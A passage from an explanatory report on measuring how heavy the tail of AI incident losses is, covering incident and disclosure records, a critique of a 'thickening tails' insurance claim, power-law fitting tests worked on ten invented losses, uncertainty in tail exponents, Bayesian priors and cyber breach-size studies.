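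Companies listed in the US must also tell investors about material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with filings by the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news. A $10 million loss could be material for a small firm but trivial for Alphabet, so there is no single loss size above which the filings form a complete record.

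Better records already exist for some harms. Mengesha and colleagues say that an analyst can read harm directly from vehicle crash filings, for example. But crash data are unlikely to settle whether AI losses in general are thin-tailed or fat-tailed, because a single crash can kill only so many people. A finding that deaths per crash are thin-tailed would not apply to losses from a faulty update that affects a whole fleet.

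### The claim that tails are thickening

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, argues that AI incidents are becoming rarer per use while the worst ones get bigger, a trend it calls "thickening tails". Its main evidence is a series of cases, starting with a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, which it dates to 2022. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, was suing Google over AI search results whose false claims had, according to the report, cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. For 2026 the report cites wrongful-death suits that it suggests could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

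The report also mentions Anthropic's Mythos models, which have found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. These findings are a good reason to expect larger losses, but they are not losses themselves. The court cases aren't directly comparable either, because Air Canada's cost is known and the later figures are claims or forecasts. The series would also rise less steadily if it began with the third entry in the AI Incident Database. That entry, dated 2018, is about harm to airplane passengers and crew, and MIT's tracker rates it 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm, though it falls outside a report on modern AI agents.

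The worst loss also tends to be larger in a larger sample. Suppose that incidents double every year, roughly as the report estimates, and that the distribution of losses never changes. For each incident in 2022 there are eight in 2025 and 16 in 2026. The worst loss of 2025 has an 8 in 9 chance of exceeding the worst of 2022, and the worst of 2026 has a 16 in 25 chance of exceeding both. There is therefore a 57% chance that the worst loss rises from 2022 to 2025 and again to 2026, whether the tail is thin or fat.

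Losses can also grow without the tail changing shape. If businesses trust AI with tasks worth ten times as much, every loss might become ten times larger, which would matter to insurers but leave α the same. Checking whether very large losses have become more common relative to large ones would require dollar figures for at least a hundred losses above $1 million from each period, which no public record has.

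CSET's analysis of cases in the AI Incident Database found that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with capability, because many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. This gives some reason to doubt that more capable models automatically do more harm. However, the finding covers only the past, and it concerns whether harm occurs more than it concerns the size of the harm.

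The evidence that incidents are becoming rarer per use is more systematic. The report combines generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an index, which rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025. Its index of usage, based on users, messages, computing volume and business spending, rose 19-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the same period. The decline appears in 44 of the 45 variants that leave out one or two of the data series. But there are only three annual data points, and the report calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

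As the report also acknowledges, the falling ratio is not evidence of how losses are distributed. The ratio could fall even as the tail gets fatter. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 incidents are very large, and developers then prevent 80% of the other 990. The very large incidents go from 1% of the total to almost 5%, and the estimated α falls, even though very large losses are no more likely than before.

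The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also built the indices. The company stands to gain if businesses conclude that AI agents are risky enough to need insurance and safe enough to get it, and the report's two trends support that conclusion. The report's many co-authors include academics, insurers and staff of AI companies, though it notes that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. The commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and readers can check the ratio because the report explains in detail how the company built the indices. The claim about tails is harder to check because it rests on a few chosen cases.

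### What a usable record would contain

Existing incident databases mainly serve people who want to prevent repeats, and they often lack enough detail even for that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database that left out these causes would give both crashes the same labels. Records used to estimate the tail of AI losses would need some of the same detail, plus several fields that matter only for measuring losses.

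| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One identifier for all losses from the same fault or attack, with the model and version | Prevents duplicates and shows common-cause events |
| Dates | When the harm began, when the entry was made and when the loss figure last changed | Separates new harm from late reporting |
| Loss | Money, deaths and people affected, each with a low and a high estimate | Gives the severity without mixing units |
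| Status of the figure | Alleged, estimated or paid | Keeps court claims apart from actual costs |
| Near miss | Yes or no, with a loss of zero if yes | Keeps harm that did not happen out of the fit |
| Role of AI | The whole loss, the part that AI added and how certain this is | Allows a comparison with the same activity without AI |
| System | What it could access, what it did and whether anyone could undo it | Separates kinds of failure that may have different tails |
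| Source | Regulator, insurer, company, court or press, and the smallest loss that the source always includes | Shows where the record is complete |
| Exposure | How much people used the system in that period | Separates more harm from more use |

Some of these fields already exist elsewhere. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a similar description of the system for insurers, including how far damage could spread and what it would cost to review. Dates can be hard to obtain. Allmendinger and colleagues could find when the harm began for only 1,036 of their 1,901 matched incidents and used the database's own date for the rest.

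Insurers could contribute to such a record without breaching confidentiality, for example by reporting that a loss was between $10 million and $100 million without naming the client. Ranges like this are enough to fit the tail of the loss distribution. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly recommends that insurers pool their data, together with public reports.

Several independent sources would also let analysts estimate how many losses go unrecorded. Wei and Heim describe US aviation, where one main system and at least ten others collect reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, and where a study estimated that 91% of collisions get reported. Suppose that insurers list 100 AI losses of a certain size, regulators list 80, and 40 are on both lists. If the lists are independent, the insurers have recorded half of the regulators' cases, so their 100 losses are about half of the total, which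 is therefore about 200. Repeating this for larger and smaller losses would show how coverage changes with size, which an analyst needs to know to correct α. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor can't be compared this way because they draw largely on the same news, so an event missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

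## Testing whether a set of losses follows a power law

The formula for α gives a value for any list of losses, even one drawn from an exponential distribution, and that value doesn't show whether a power law fits. The analyst therefore has to test the fit separately, and Clauset and colleagues set out a widely used way to do so. All exponents below are tail exponents, which are one lower than the density exponents in their paper.

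### Why a straight line is not enough

Taking logarithms of S(x) = (u/x)^α gives ln S(x) = α ln u − α ln x. A power law is therefore a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot (one with logarithmic scales on both axes). The traditional test, which dates back to Pareto's work on wealth, is to plot the data and look for such a line.

Other distributions also look straight over the range that a small sample covers. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots were roughly straight. A regression line doesn't help much, because it can fit closely even when the data don't follow a power law.

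Estimating α from the slope can also produce large errors. The same paper generated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 1.5 and fitted lines to them by least squares. Lines fitted to histograms gave an α of 0.39 or 0.19, depending on the width of the bars. Either estimate implies an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite. The calculated margins of error were 0.05 or less, far too small to reflect the mistake. Lines fitted to the survival function gave much closer estimates, 1.48 and 1.49.

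### The procedure, worked on ten losses

Take ten invented losses, in millions of dollars: 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.6, 3.5, 5, 9, 20 and 100.

The first step is to choose the threshold u, because few quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values. A threshold that is too low includes losses outside the tail and biases α, while one that is too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues try each loss in the list as the threshold. Each time, they fit α to the losses at or above it and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D. This is the largest gap, at any loss size, between the share of those losses up to that size and the share the fitted power law predicts. They choose the threshold with the smallest D. For the ten losses, D is 0.10 at a threshold of 1 and larger at every higher threshold, so this method keeps all ten.

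This method is more objective than choosing the threshold by eye, but it needs a lot of data. In a deliberately difficult test, it needed about 1,000 values above the threshold to locate it well. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) notes that Newman's earlier paper and the one by Clauset and colleagues analysed 11 of the same phenomena but reported different exponents. It attributes the differences to the fitting ranges and the handling of the estimator.

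The next step is to estimate α by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed losses most probable. For n losses at or above the threshold,

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

The ten logarithms add up to 14.90, so α is 10/14.90, or 0.67. Without the $100 million loss, they add up to 10.29 and α is 9/10.29, or 0.87. Both values imply an infinite mean, though ten losses are far too few for a precise estimate.

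The formula is for amounts that can take any value, such as money. Death tolls are whole numbers, and using the formula on them can give a badly wrong estimate of α when the threshold is low. On simulated whole-number data with a true α of 1.5 and a threshold of 1, it gave 3.46. Replacing u with u − ½ in the formula reduces the error to about 1% when the threshold is 6 or more.

The third step tests whether the power law is plausible. The analyst simulates many lists of the same length, drawing the losses above the threshold from the fitted power law and those below it from the real list. They then fit a new threshold and a new α to each simulated list and measure its D. The p-value is the share of simulated lists with a larger D than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, and recommend about 2,500 simulations to get p right to two decimal places. Refitting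 every list is essential because a curve fitted to a list lies closer to it than one fixed in advance. Without refitting, the simulated lists would tend to have larger Ds, and p would be too high.

For the ten losses, p is close to 1 because D is 0.10, the smallest value possible for a list of ten. At the smallest loss, the fitted share is zero but the actual share is a tenth, so D can't be lower. This high p is not strong support for a power law, because lognormal and exponential samples of 100 values or fewer also passed on average in the paper's simulations.

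### Comparing the power law with its rivals

The last step is to check whether another distribution fits as well or better. The analyst fits each rival to the losses above the threshold and calculates R, the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. R is positive if the power law fits better and negative if the rival does. A second p-value shows whether R is far enough from zero to trust its sign, and in this comparison a small p-value means that one distribution is clearly better.

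Besides the exponential and the lognormal, the usual rivals are:

- the stretched exponential, whose survival function falls as e^(−λx^β). With β below 1 it is heavy-tailed, but it still falls faster than any power law.
- the power law with a cutoff, whose density is proportional to x^(−α−1)·e^(−λx). It resembles a power law up to sizes of around 1/λ and then falls exponentially. Setting λ to zero gives the plain power law, so the version with a cutoff always fits at least as well, and the comparison needs a modified test.

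The ten losses are about 1,300 times as probable under the best-fitting power law as under the best-fitting exponential, with a p-value of 0.05. Nearly all the evidence against a thin tail comes from the $100 million loss. Without that loss, the ratio drops to about 3 and the p-value rises to 0.58.

The lognormal is much harder to rule out. Its best fit makes the ten losses almost exactly as probable as the power law does, but the mean of losses above $1 million is about $50 million under the lognormal and infinite under the power law. The power law fit covers only losses above its threshold, while the lognormal fit implies that more than 700 losses below $1 million accompanied these ten. An analyst with a complete record of small losses could check this by counting them.

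The lognormal is also hard to exclude because, with a large enough σ and a low enough μ, the part of it above a threshold can match any power law as closely as one likes. No list of losses can therefore rule out every lognormal, although a long one can rule out the power law in favour of a lognormal. In the simulations by Clauset and colleagues, R increasingly favoured the power law as samples from a true power law grew, but this can happen only if the fitting does not reach such extreme parameters.

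The same paper tested 24 real data sets that people had thought followed power laws, and rejected the power law for seven of them, including wealth, forest fires and earthquakes. Among the other 17, only the frequency of words in *Moby Dick* was a convincing case of a power law. Deaths in terrorist attacks (α = 1.4) and the intensity of wars (α = 0.7) fit a power law, but a lognormal or a stretched exponential is also plausible for both. The paper ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of web downloads.

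For nearly a dozen of the data sets, a power law with a cutoff fit clearly better than one without. Losses with a cutoff can still be dangerous. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) shows that sums of capped power-law losses can behave as if they were heavy-tailed or light-tailed, depending on how high the cap is relative to the sample size. The paper notes that nobody observes the cap in practice.

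### The extreme-value route

Statisticians in insurance and finance often start from the generalized Pareto distribution instead. The amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow this distribution, as del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart (2011) recall in *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails*. Analysts don't have to assume a fat tail, because the fitted shape parameter ξ (which is 1/α for a fat tail) can also be zero, as it should be for an exponential tail.

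Fitting the distribution to the ten losses above a threshold of 1 gives a ξ of about 1.5, and so an α of about 0.65. Without the largest loss, ξ is about 0.8 and α about 1.3, so whether the fitted mean is infinite depends on one loss. Removing that loss from the simpler power-law fit raised α only from 0.67 to 0.87, because it has just one parameter. The approximation can also mislead, because a lognormal with a large σ will show a clearly positive ξ at any threshold that leaves enough losses to fit.

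Two plots usually help analysts choose the threshold. The mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold, the average amount by which larger losses exceed it. The line is flat for an exponential distribution and rises with slope 1/(α − 1) for a power law with a finite mean. The Hill plot shows the maximum-likelihood estimate of α at each threshold, and analysts look for a range of thresholds where the estimate is stable. By convention, the Hill plot counts only losses strictly above the threshold, so it starts at 9/14.90, or 0.60, rather than 0.67.

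| Threshold ($ million) | Mean excess, all ten losses | Mean excess, without the largest | Hill estimate of α, all ten losses | Hill estimate of α, without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 21 | 6.0 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 38 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 51 | 11 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 80 | none left | 0.62 | none left |

With all ten losses, the mean excess rises steeply, as it should for a fat tail. The slope from the first point to the last is about 3.4, which corresponds to an α of 1.3. But the slope can understate how fat the tail is, because the formula assumes that the mean exists, so a rising line always gives an α above 1. A lognormal also produces a rising line, and the points on the right are averages of one or two losses.

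The Hill estimates for all ten losses are very steady, but this is weaker evidence of a power law than it seems, because every estimate uses the $100 million loss. Without that loss, the estimates climb from 0.78 to 1.25 with no stable stretch. The Hill plot also assumes a power law, so it gives a positive α even for thin-tailed losses. Clauset and colleagues consider it a subjective way to choose a threshold.

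An analyst who tries many thresholds will eventually find one that supports a fat tail by chance. del Castillo and colleagues address this by combining several thresholds in a single test. The test uses the standard deviation of the excesses divided by their mean, a ratio that equals 1 at every threshold only for an exponential distribution. They also plotted this ratio for 25 years of daily changes in the dollar–yen exchange rate. The 2,000 largest gains were consistent with an exponential tail, but the 2,000 largest losses were not.

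### A small p-value mistaken for confirmation

In the third step of the procedure above, the power law is the null hypothesis, so a small p-value counts against it. This differs from most research, where a small p-value favors the researcher's theory because the null hypothesis is that there is no effect.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, appear to have taken evidence against a power law as evidence for one. They studied 601 technical exploits in decentralized finance (financial services that run as programs on blockchains), with total losses of $9.6 billion. They report that the losses follow a power law with α of about 1.33, D = 0.150 and p < 0.001, "confirming that risk is driven by fat-tail events".

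They don't say which hypothesis the p-value tests, but the reported values suggest it is the power law. A standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of a fixed power law gives p < 0.001 for a D of 0.150 whenever there are more than about 170 losses. If all 601 were above the threshold, p would be a few in a trillion. Fitting α to the same losses first makes a D this large even less likely under a power law. If the power law is the hypothesis being tested, their test rejects it. They also don't report a threshold or a comparison with a lognormal.

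It is also unclear whether 1.33 is the exponent of the density or of the survival function. If it were the density exponent, the survival function's exponent, α, would be 0.33, and the largest loss would typically make up about two thirds of the total, or more than $6 billion. The theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge, one of the largest exploits they discuss, is less than 7% of the total. So α is more likely to be 1.33, which would make the mean finite.

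The losses may still be fat-tailed. Fewer than 50 of the 601 exploits, or about 8%, account for roughly 80% of the money. Under an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, the top 8% would account for only about 29%. A pure power law with α = 1.33 would give them about 54%, though many very small losses below the threshold could explain the gap between 54% and 80%. The study provides good evidence that a few exploits account for most of the losses, but not that loss sizes follow a power law.

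*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of test to cyber-insurance claims and interpreted the result correctly. The p-value of 0.524 left the power law plausible, but comparisons with a lognormal and with a power law with a cutoff were inconclusive.

### How many losses it takes

Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, argue that it is surprisingly hard to tell exponential tails from power-law tails with popular methods, and that clear answers need "particularly large samples". The sample size needed depends on the exponent, α. *Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* (2010) presents a test that is very good at detecting power laws with α of 1 or 2 and finds, in line with Heyde and Kou, that the test gets worse as α rises.

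Each loss above the threshold adds, on average, a fixed amount to the log-likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the best-fitting rival. The table gives a rough estimate of how many losses it takes for the expected total to reach odds of 100 to 1. The lognormal is the one from the first section, with σ = 2 and a mean of 1.

| True distribution | Rival | Losses needed above the threshold |
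|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.5 | Exponential | 11 |
| Power law, α = 2 | Exponential | 24 |
| Power law, α = 4 | Exponential | 122 |
| Lognormal, above its mean | Power law | about 300 |
| Lognormal, above ten times its mean | Power law | about 1,000 |

These are best-case figures because they assume the analyst knows the threshold and has only two candidates to compare. For the power laws, much of the average comes from rare, enormous losses, so a typical record needs to be longer. Clauset and colleagues had 59 US blackouts above their threshold, with α at 1.3, and still could not firmly rule out an exponential.

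Telling a lognormal from a power law takes far more data, and raising the threshold makes it harder. Only 1.6% of losses from this lognormal exceed ten times the mean, so collecting 1,000 losses that large would take a record of more than 60,000. Public records of AI incidents contain far fewer, so we will probably have to use something other than the fit to choose between a lognormal and a power law for AI losses. Clauset and colleagues recommend asking in such cases whether a known mechanism would produce one distribution or the other.

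## How far to trust a tail exponent estimated from few losses

Even if AI losses follow a power law above some threshold, an analyst still has to estimate the tail exponent α from a list of losses, and a short list is consistent with a wide range of values. That range often includes 1, so the analyst can't tell whether the mean loss is finite.

### The standard error of α

For n losses above a known threshold u, the logarithm of the likelihood of α is

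n ln α − α Σ ln(xᵢ/u) + terms without α

This peaks at the estimate used earlier, n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u). A sharp peak means that nearby values of α explain the losses much less well. The curvature at the peak is n/α², and the standard error is one divided by its square root:

standard error = α/√n

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the error in the same way, from the width of the peak.

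A tail exponent estimated at 0.9 from 24 losses has a standard error of 0.18, which gives a 95% range of 0.54 to 1.26 (1.96 standard errors each way). At the bottom of that range, a loss ten times larger is 3.5 times rarer, and at the top it is 18 times rarer. The mean loss is infinite for exponents up to 1 and finite above that, so the range includes both cases.

The number of losses needed to settle that question depends on how close α is to 1.

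| True α | Losses needed for the 95% range around a correct estimate to exclude 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 311 |
| 1.1 | 465 |
| 1.2 | 138 |
| 1.5 | 35 |
| 2 | 16 |

A few dozen losses can be enough to tell whether the tail exponent α is above or below 1 if it is far from 1. Estimating α to within 0.1 when it is near 1 takes about 380 losses.

Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 tail losses as a rule of thumb for a reliable estimate. This mainly reduces bias. With n losses, the formula gives on average n/(n − 1) times the true α, which is 11% too high with ten losses and 2% too high with 50. The standard error with 50 losses is still 14% of α, so an estimate of 1.2 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.87 to 1.53.

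### How many years of AI incidents that would take

The AI Incident Database added 362 incidents in 2025, few of which had a loss figure. If 5% of 400 incidents a year had a known loss above a threshold such as $1 million, an analyst would have 20 usable losses a year. The table shows how long it would take to collect 380 losses, assuming that they are independent and that the tail doesn't change during that time.

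| Usable losses in the first year | No growth | 30% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 20 | 19 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 50 | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |

The right-hand column is less encouraging than it looks because, if incidents double every year, more than half of the record comes from the latest year. The AI systems behind those incidents may differ a lot from those at the start. Estimating separate exponents for failures and misuse also takes about 380 losses of each kind.

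### Carrying the error out to a much larger loss

The chance that a loss above the threshold u exceeds x is (u/x)^α, so small errors in α become large errors in the chance of an extreme loss. The ten invented losses from the previous section had a threshold of $1 million, a maximum of $100 million and an estimated α of 0.67. The simple formula for the range of α is crude for so few losses, but an exact version based on the chi-squared distribution gives 0.32 to 1.15. The chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds $10 billion, 100 times the largest of the ten, is about 1 in 19 if α is 0.32 and about 1 in 40,000 if α is 1.15.

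| α | Chance that the next loss exceeds $10 billion | Chance of at least one such loss in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1 in 19 | 99.5% |
| 0.67 | 1 in 480 | 19% |
| 1.15 | 1 in 39,000 | 0.3% |

The ten losses are therefore compatible with a near-certain $10 billion loss and with a very unlikely one.

Using only the best estimate of α also understates the chance on average. Weighting every possible α by how well it explains the ten losses puts the chance at about 1 in 200, more than twice the figure for α = 0.67, because low values of α raise the chance more than high values lower it. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (Taleb, 2012) shows that for large enough losses, the lowest possible α almost entirely determines the chance, however improbable that α is. If losses have no cap, any nonzero probability that α is 1 or less makes the expected loss infinite.

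Opdyke (2014), in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Large US banks had to hold enough capital to cover a one-in-a-thousand-year total of losses from fraud, errors and the like. In one of his simulations the correct amount was $391 million, but 1,000 estimates from simulated loss records averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million. He attributes the overestimation to the same effect, Jensen's inequality.

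The two arguments are compatible because they average over different things. Opdyke assumes one true distribution and averages over the many records it could produce. Taleb starts from the record we have and averages over the distributions that could have produced it. The ten-loss example shows both effects. If the true α is 0.67, the estimated chance of a $10 billion loss averages 0.47% across many lists of ten losses, against a true value of 0.21%, yet 54% of those lists give an estimate that is too low. Opdyke's correction matters for a rule that a regulator applies to many banks. Someone with a single record of AI losses should average over α, as Taleb does.

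A longer record helps less than one might hope. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, of which roughly a thousand killed at least ten people. They removed the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749, and used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability of an event that large. They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing thousands of new lists of attacks at random from the real list and refitting the model to each.

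With the threshold fixed at ten deaths, α was about 1.4 and the chance of at least one such attack over the period was 30%, with a 90% range of 20% to 41%. Re-estimating the threshold for each list as well raised the chance to 35% and widened the range to 18% to 67%. Some lists gave a threshold of four or five deaths and an average α of only 1.21. Using a lognormal tail lowered the chance to 11%. The estimates vary this much even though the event was less than six times as large as the next largest, rather than 100 times as large.

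Even these ranges may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. They tried six set-ups, each with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 values. The 90% ranges contained the true probability about 90% of the time in four set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

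### Why the average loss usually comes out too low

If losses follow a power law with α = 1.1 above a threshold of $1 million, their true mean is $11 million, but about 93% of them are smaller than that. The mean is high because of rare, large losses that a short record probably doesn't contain.

Only one loss in n exceeds u·n^(1/α), and losses above that size account for a share of the true mean equal to

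n^(−(1 − 1/α))

| Number of losses (α = 1.1) | Size that one loss in n exceeds | Share of the true mean from larger losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $66 million | 66% |
| 10,000 | $4.3 billion | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | $285 billion | 28% |

Getting the share down to 10% would take 100 billion losses.

The average of a longer record is closer to the true mean, but it is almost as likely to be too low. For a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the chance that the average is too low approaches 1/α as the record grows. For α = 1.1 that is 91%, compared with 93% for a single loss. The other 9% of records contain at least one enormous loss, and their averages are too high, sometimes by a very large factor.

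*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) measures how quickly averages settle under different distributions. For a power law with α = 3, it takes 543 observations to get an average as stable as 30 observations from a normal distribution would give, even though the variance is finite and many analysts would treat the distribution as harmless. At α of about 1.14, where the top 20% hold 80% of the total, it takes over a billion more observations than the normal does. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* puts the number at 10¹¹ for a nearly identical exponent, and no record of AI losses will ever be that long.

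Taleb concludes that nobody can properly estimate the mean of a very fat-tailed loss from the sample average. He recommends estimating α first, then calculating the mean as αu/(α − 1), which accounts for large losses missing from the record. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies a similar idea to war deaths. At its lower thresholds, the mean implied by the fitted tail is almost three times the sample average.

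Calculating the mean from the estimated α avoids the bias of the sample average, but the result can still be imprecise. The method works well when α is comfortably above 1. With 100 losses and an estimate of 2, the 95% range for the mean is 1.7 to 2.6 times the threshold. With 50 losses and an estimate of 1.2, the range runs from 2.9 times the threshold to infinity.

### Errors that the formula leaves out

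The standard error is valid only if the analyst knows the threshold, the loss figures are accurate and the losses are independent. Each condition is doubtful for AI losses.

Setting the threshold so high that it discards half of the losses raises the standard error by 41%. Clauset and colleagues, who choose the threshold with the smallest D, consider it acceptable to err slightly on the high side. But *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) shows that even when every loss follows the power law and it would be best to keep them all, their method keeps only a random share, however long the record. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), a review, confirms that the resulting thresholds tend to be too high and the errors in α larger than necessary. In one of their simulations, though, Cui and colleagues found that the method set the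 threshold too low and made the tail look too fat, so there is no standard correction, and it is better to report α for several thresholds.

News reports often round losses to one significant figure. With a threshold of $1 million and a true α of 1, this raises the estimate to 1.11, because losses just above the threshold, and some just below it, are all recorded as $1 million. Lowering the threshold in the formula to $950,000, the smallest loss that rounds to $1 million, cuts the error to about 5%. If a record gives only the nearest power of ten, nine tenths of the entries equal the threshold and the estimate rises to 3.9. An analyst with such a record should fit the number of losses in each band, not the rounded amounts.

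A mistake in the largest figure also matters. If the $100 million loss in the invented list were really $10 million, the estimate of α would rise from 0.67 to 0.79, and the chance of a loss above $10 billion would fall by two thirds. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae, 2010) proposes estimators that limit the influence of any single loss, since nobody can be sure whether an extreme loss was a one-off or could happen again. Taleb objects that a measure may stay stable after an extreme event because it is uninformative. His objection is strong for tail estimates, because the largest losses carry much of the information about the tail. Checking the largest figures by hand protects against recording errors better than giving those figures less weight.

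Losses that share a cause contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If ten faulty models cause ten losses each, and the logarithms of losses from the same model have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is 100/(1 + 9ρ). With ρ = 0.5, that is about 18, and the true standard error is 2.3 times what the formula for independent losses gives. Three companies supply the models behind most AI agents, so many AI losses could realistically share a cause. Clauset and Woodard treat the death toll of each terrorist attack as an independent draw from an unchanging distribution. They consider this assumption defensible for terrorism worldwide over decades but say it would be foolish to rely on it in detail.

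Formulas for sampling error don't account for losses that are systematically missing from past data. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two types of attacker. Attackers who want money target individual victims and cause limited losses, while those who want disruption target shared infrastructure and cause a catastrophe. Nearly all past incidents come from the first type, so a tail fitted to them is little help in estimating losses from the second, no matter how many incidents there are. This result follows from the model's assumption that the two types choose different targets, and the model doesn't show how common the second type is.

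### Adding outside data and expert judgement

When a record is short, an analyst can combine it with other information by Bayes' rule. The analyst first describes what other evidence suggests about α as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the losses. If the prior is a gamma distribution, the updated estimate is

α = (a + n) / (b + Σ ln(xᵢ/u))

The prior has the same effect as observing *a* earlier losses whose logarithms add up to *b*. It is centred on *a*/*b*, and a larger *a* gives it more weight.

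Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, extend this method to include expert opinion and test it on 15 simulated losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 4. The prior stands for data from other banks and is centred on 4.5, with a = 4 and b = 0.89. One expert puts α at 3.5, and the model gives that opinion a standard deviation of half the true α. After n losses, the probability density of α is then proportional to

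α^(n−1) · e^(−ωα − 14/α)

where ω is 0.89 plus the sum of the logarithms. The 14 is the expert's 3.5 multiplied by four, the weight that this standard deviation implies. Applied to the published losses, the method gives these estimates:

| Losses so far | Losses alone | With data from other banks | With the expert as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
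| 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The estimate from the losses alone drops from 7.3 after the third loss to 2.7 after the fifth, which is the largest of the 15. The combined estimate changes much less. By the fifteenth loss, the three methods give nearly the same estimate, because the losses then have a weight of about 80% relative to the data from other banks.

This example is favorable to the method, since the other banks' data and the expert's estimate are both close to the truth and err in opposite directions. Lambrigger and colleagues do test a mistaken expert, but only on how often losses occur. The expert expected 0.4 losses a year when the true rate was 0.6, and the combined estimate was still better than one based on the record alone for about the first ten years.

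A wrong prior for α can cause much larger errors. The next table uses the same ten invented losses. For each of four priors, it gives the chance that the next loss exceeds $10 billion, averaged over the possible values of α.

| Prior centred on | Prior worth 4 losses | Prior worth 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.7 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 410 |
| α = 2 | 1 in 440 | 1 in 120,000 |

If the true α is 0.67, the correct chance is 1 in 480, and a confident prior centred on 2 understates it by a factor of 250. The record would have to grow to about 41 similar losses before the estimate of α under that prior fell below 1. With the weak priors, the choice of centre changes the estimated chance by a factor of only 2.5.

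Data cannot correct a prior that rules out the true value of α. Lambrigger and colleagues note that their model allows α to be below 1, where the mean is infinite, and that an analyst who wants a finite mean can restrict α to values above 1. No number of losses could then show that the mean is infinite.

Using expert opinion to set the prior also has problems. Lambrigger and colleagues assume that experts are unbiased and form their views without seeing the losses. Experts on AI have mostly read the same incident reports, so adding their opinions to a fit of those incidents would count some of the evidence twice. If the experts share an error, asking more of them won't remove it.

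Losses from other organisations may not be comparable. Horbenko and colleagues point out that one pool of bank losses starts at €20,000 and another at $1 million, and that it is unclear whether one bank's loss could happen at another, or on what scale. Henderson and colleagues had too few cyber catastrophes for a proper test, so they added many smaller cyber events, assuming that both kinds follow the same distribution. If that assumption is wrong, the extra losses make the estimate of α look more precise without making it more accurate for catastrophes.

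## What cyber losses show

Cyber losses are probably the closest comparison for AI losses. They come from software, they include both accidents and attacks, and one fault can hit thousands of firms that use the same product. Most of the research concerns data breaches, in which thieves steal personal records, such as card numbers or passwords, or an organisation exposes them by mistake. Every US state requires organisations to disclose breaches, and many disclosures include the number of records involved, so analysts have thousands of events of known size.

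### Three studies of breach sizes

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analysed 956 breaches, mostly in the US, from 2000 to November 2008. The largest exposed more than 90 million records held by the retailer TJX. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. A breach ten times larger was therefore only five times rarer, and the mean is infinite unless something caps the size of a breach.

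They tested the power law against the stretched exponential, which becomes a power law at one extreme of its parameters. Above 70,000 records, the stretched exponential fitted no better, so its extra parameter was unnecessary. Below that size it fitted better, which they attributed to missing data. Millions of infected home computers should have produced a huge number of small thefts, but the database contained almost none.

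The number of breaches grew quickly until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the distribution of their sizes stayed the same throughout. But with α at 0.7, doubling the observation period typically makes the total number of stolen records about 2.7 times larger, so breaches would seem to be getting worse even if they arrived at a constant rate.

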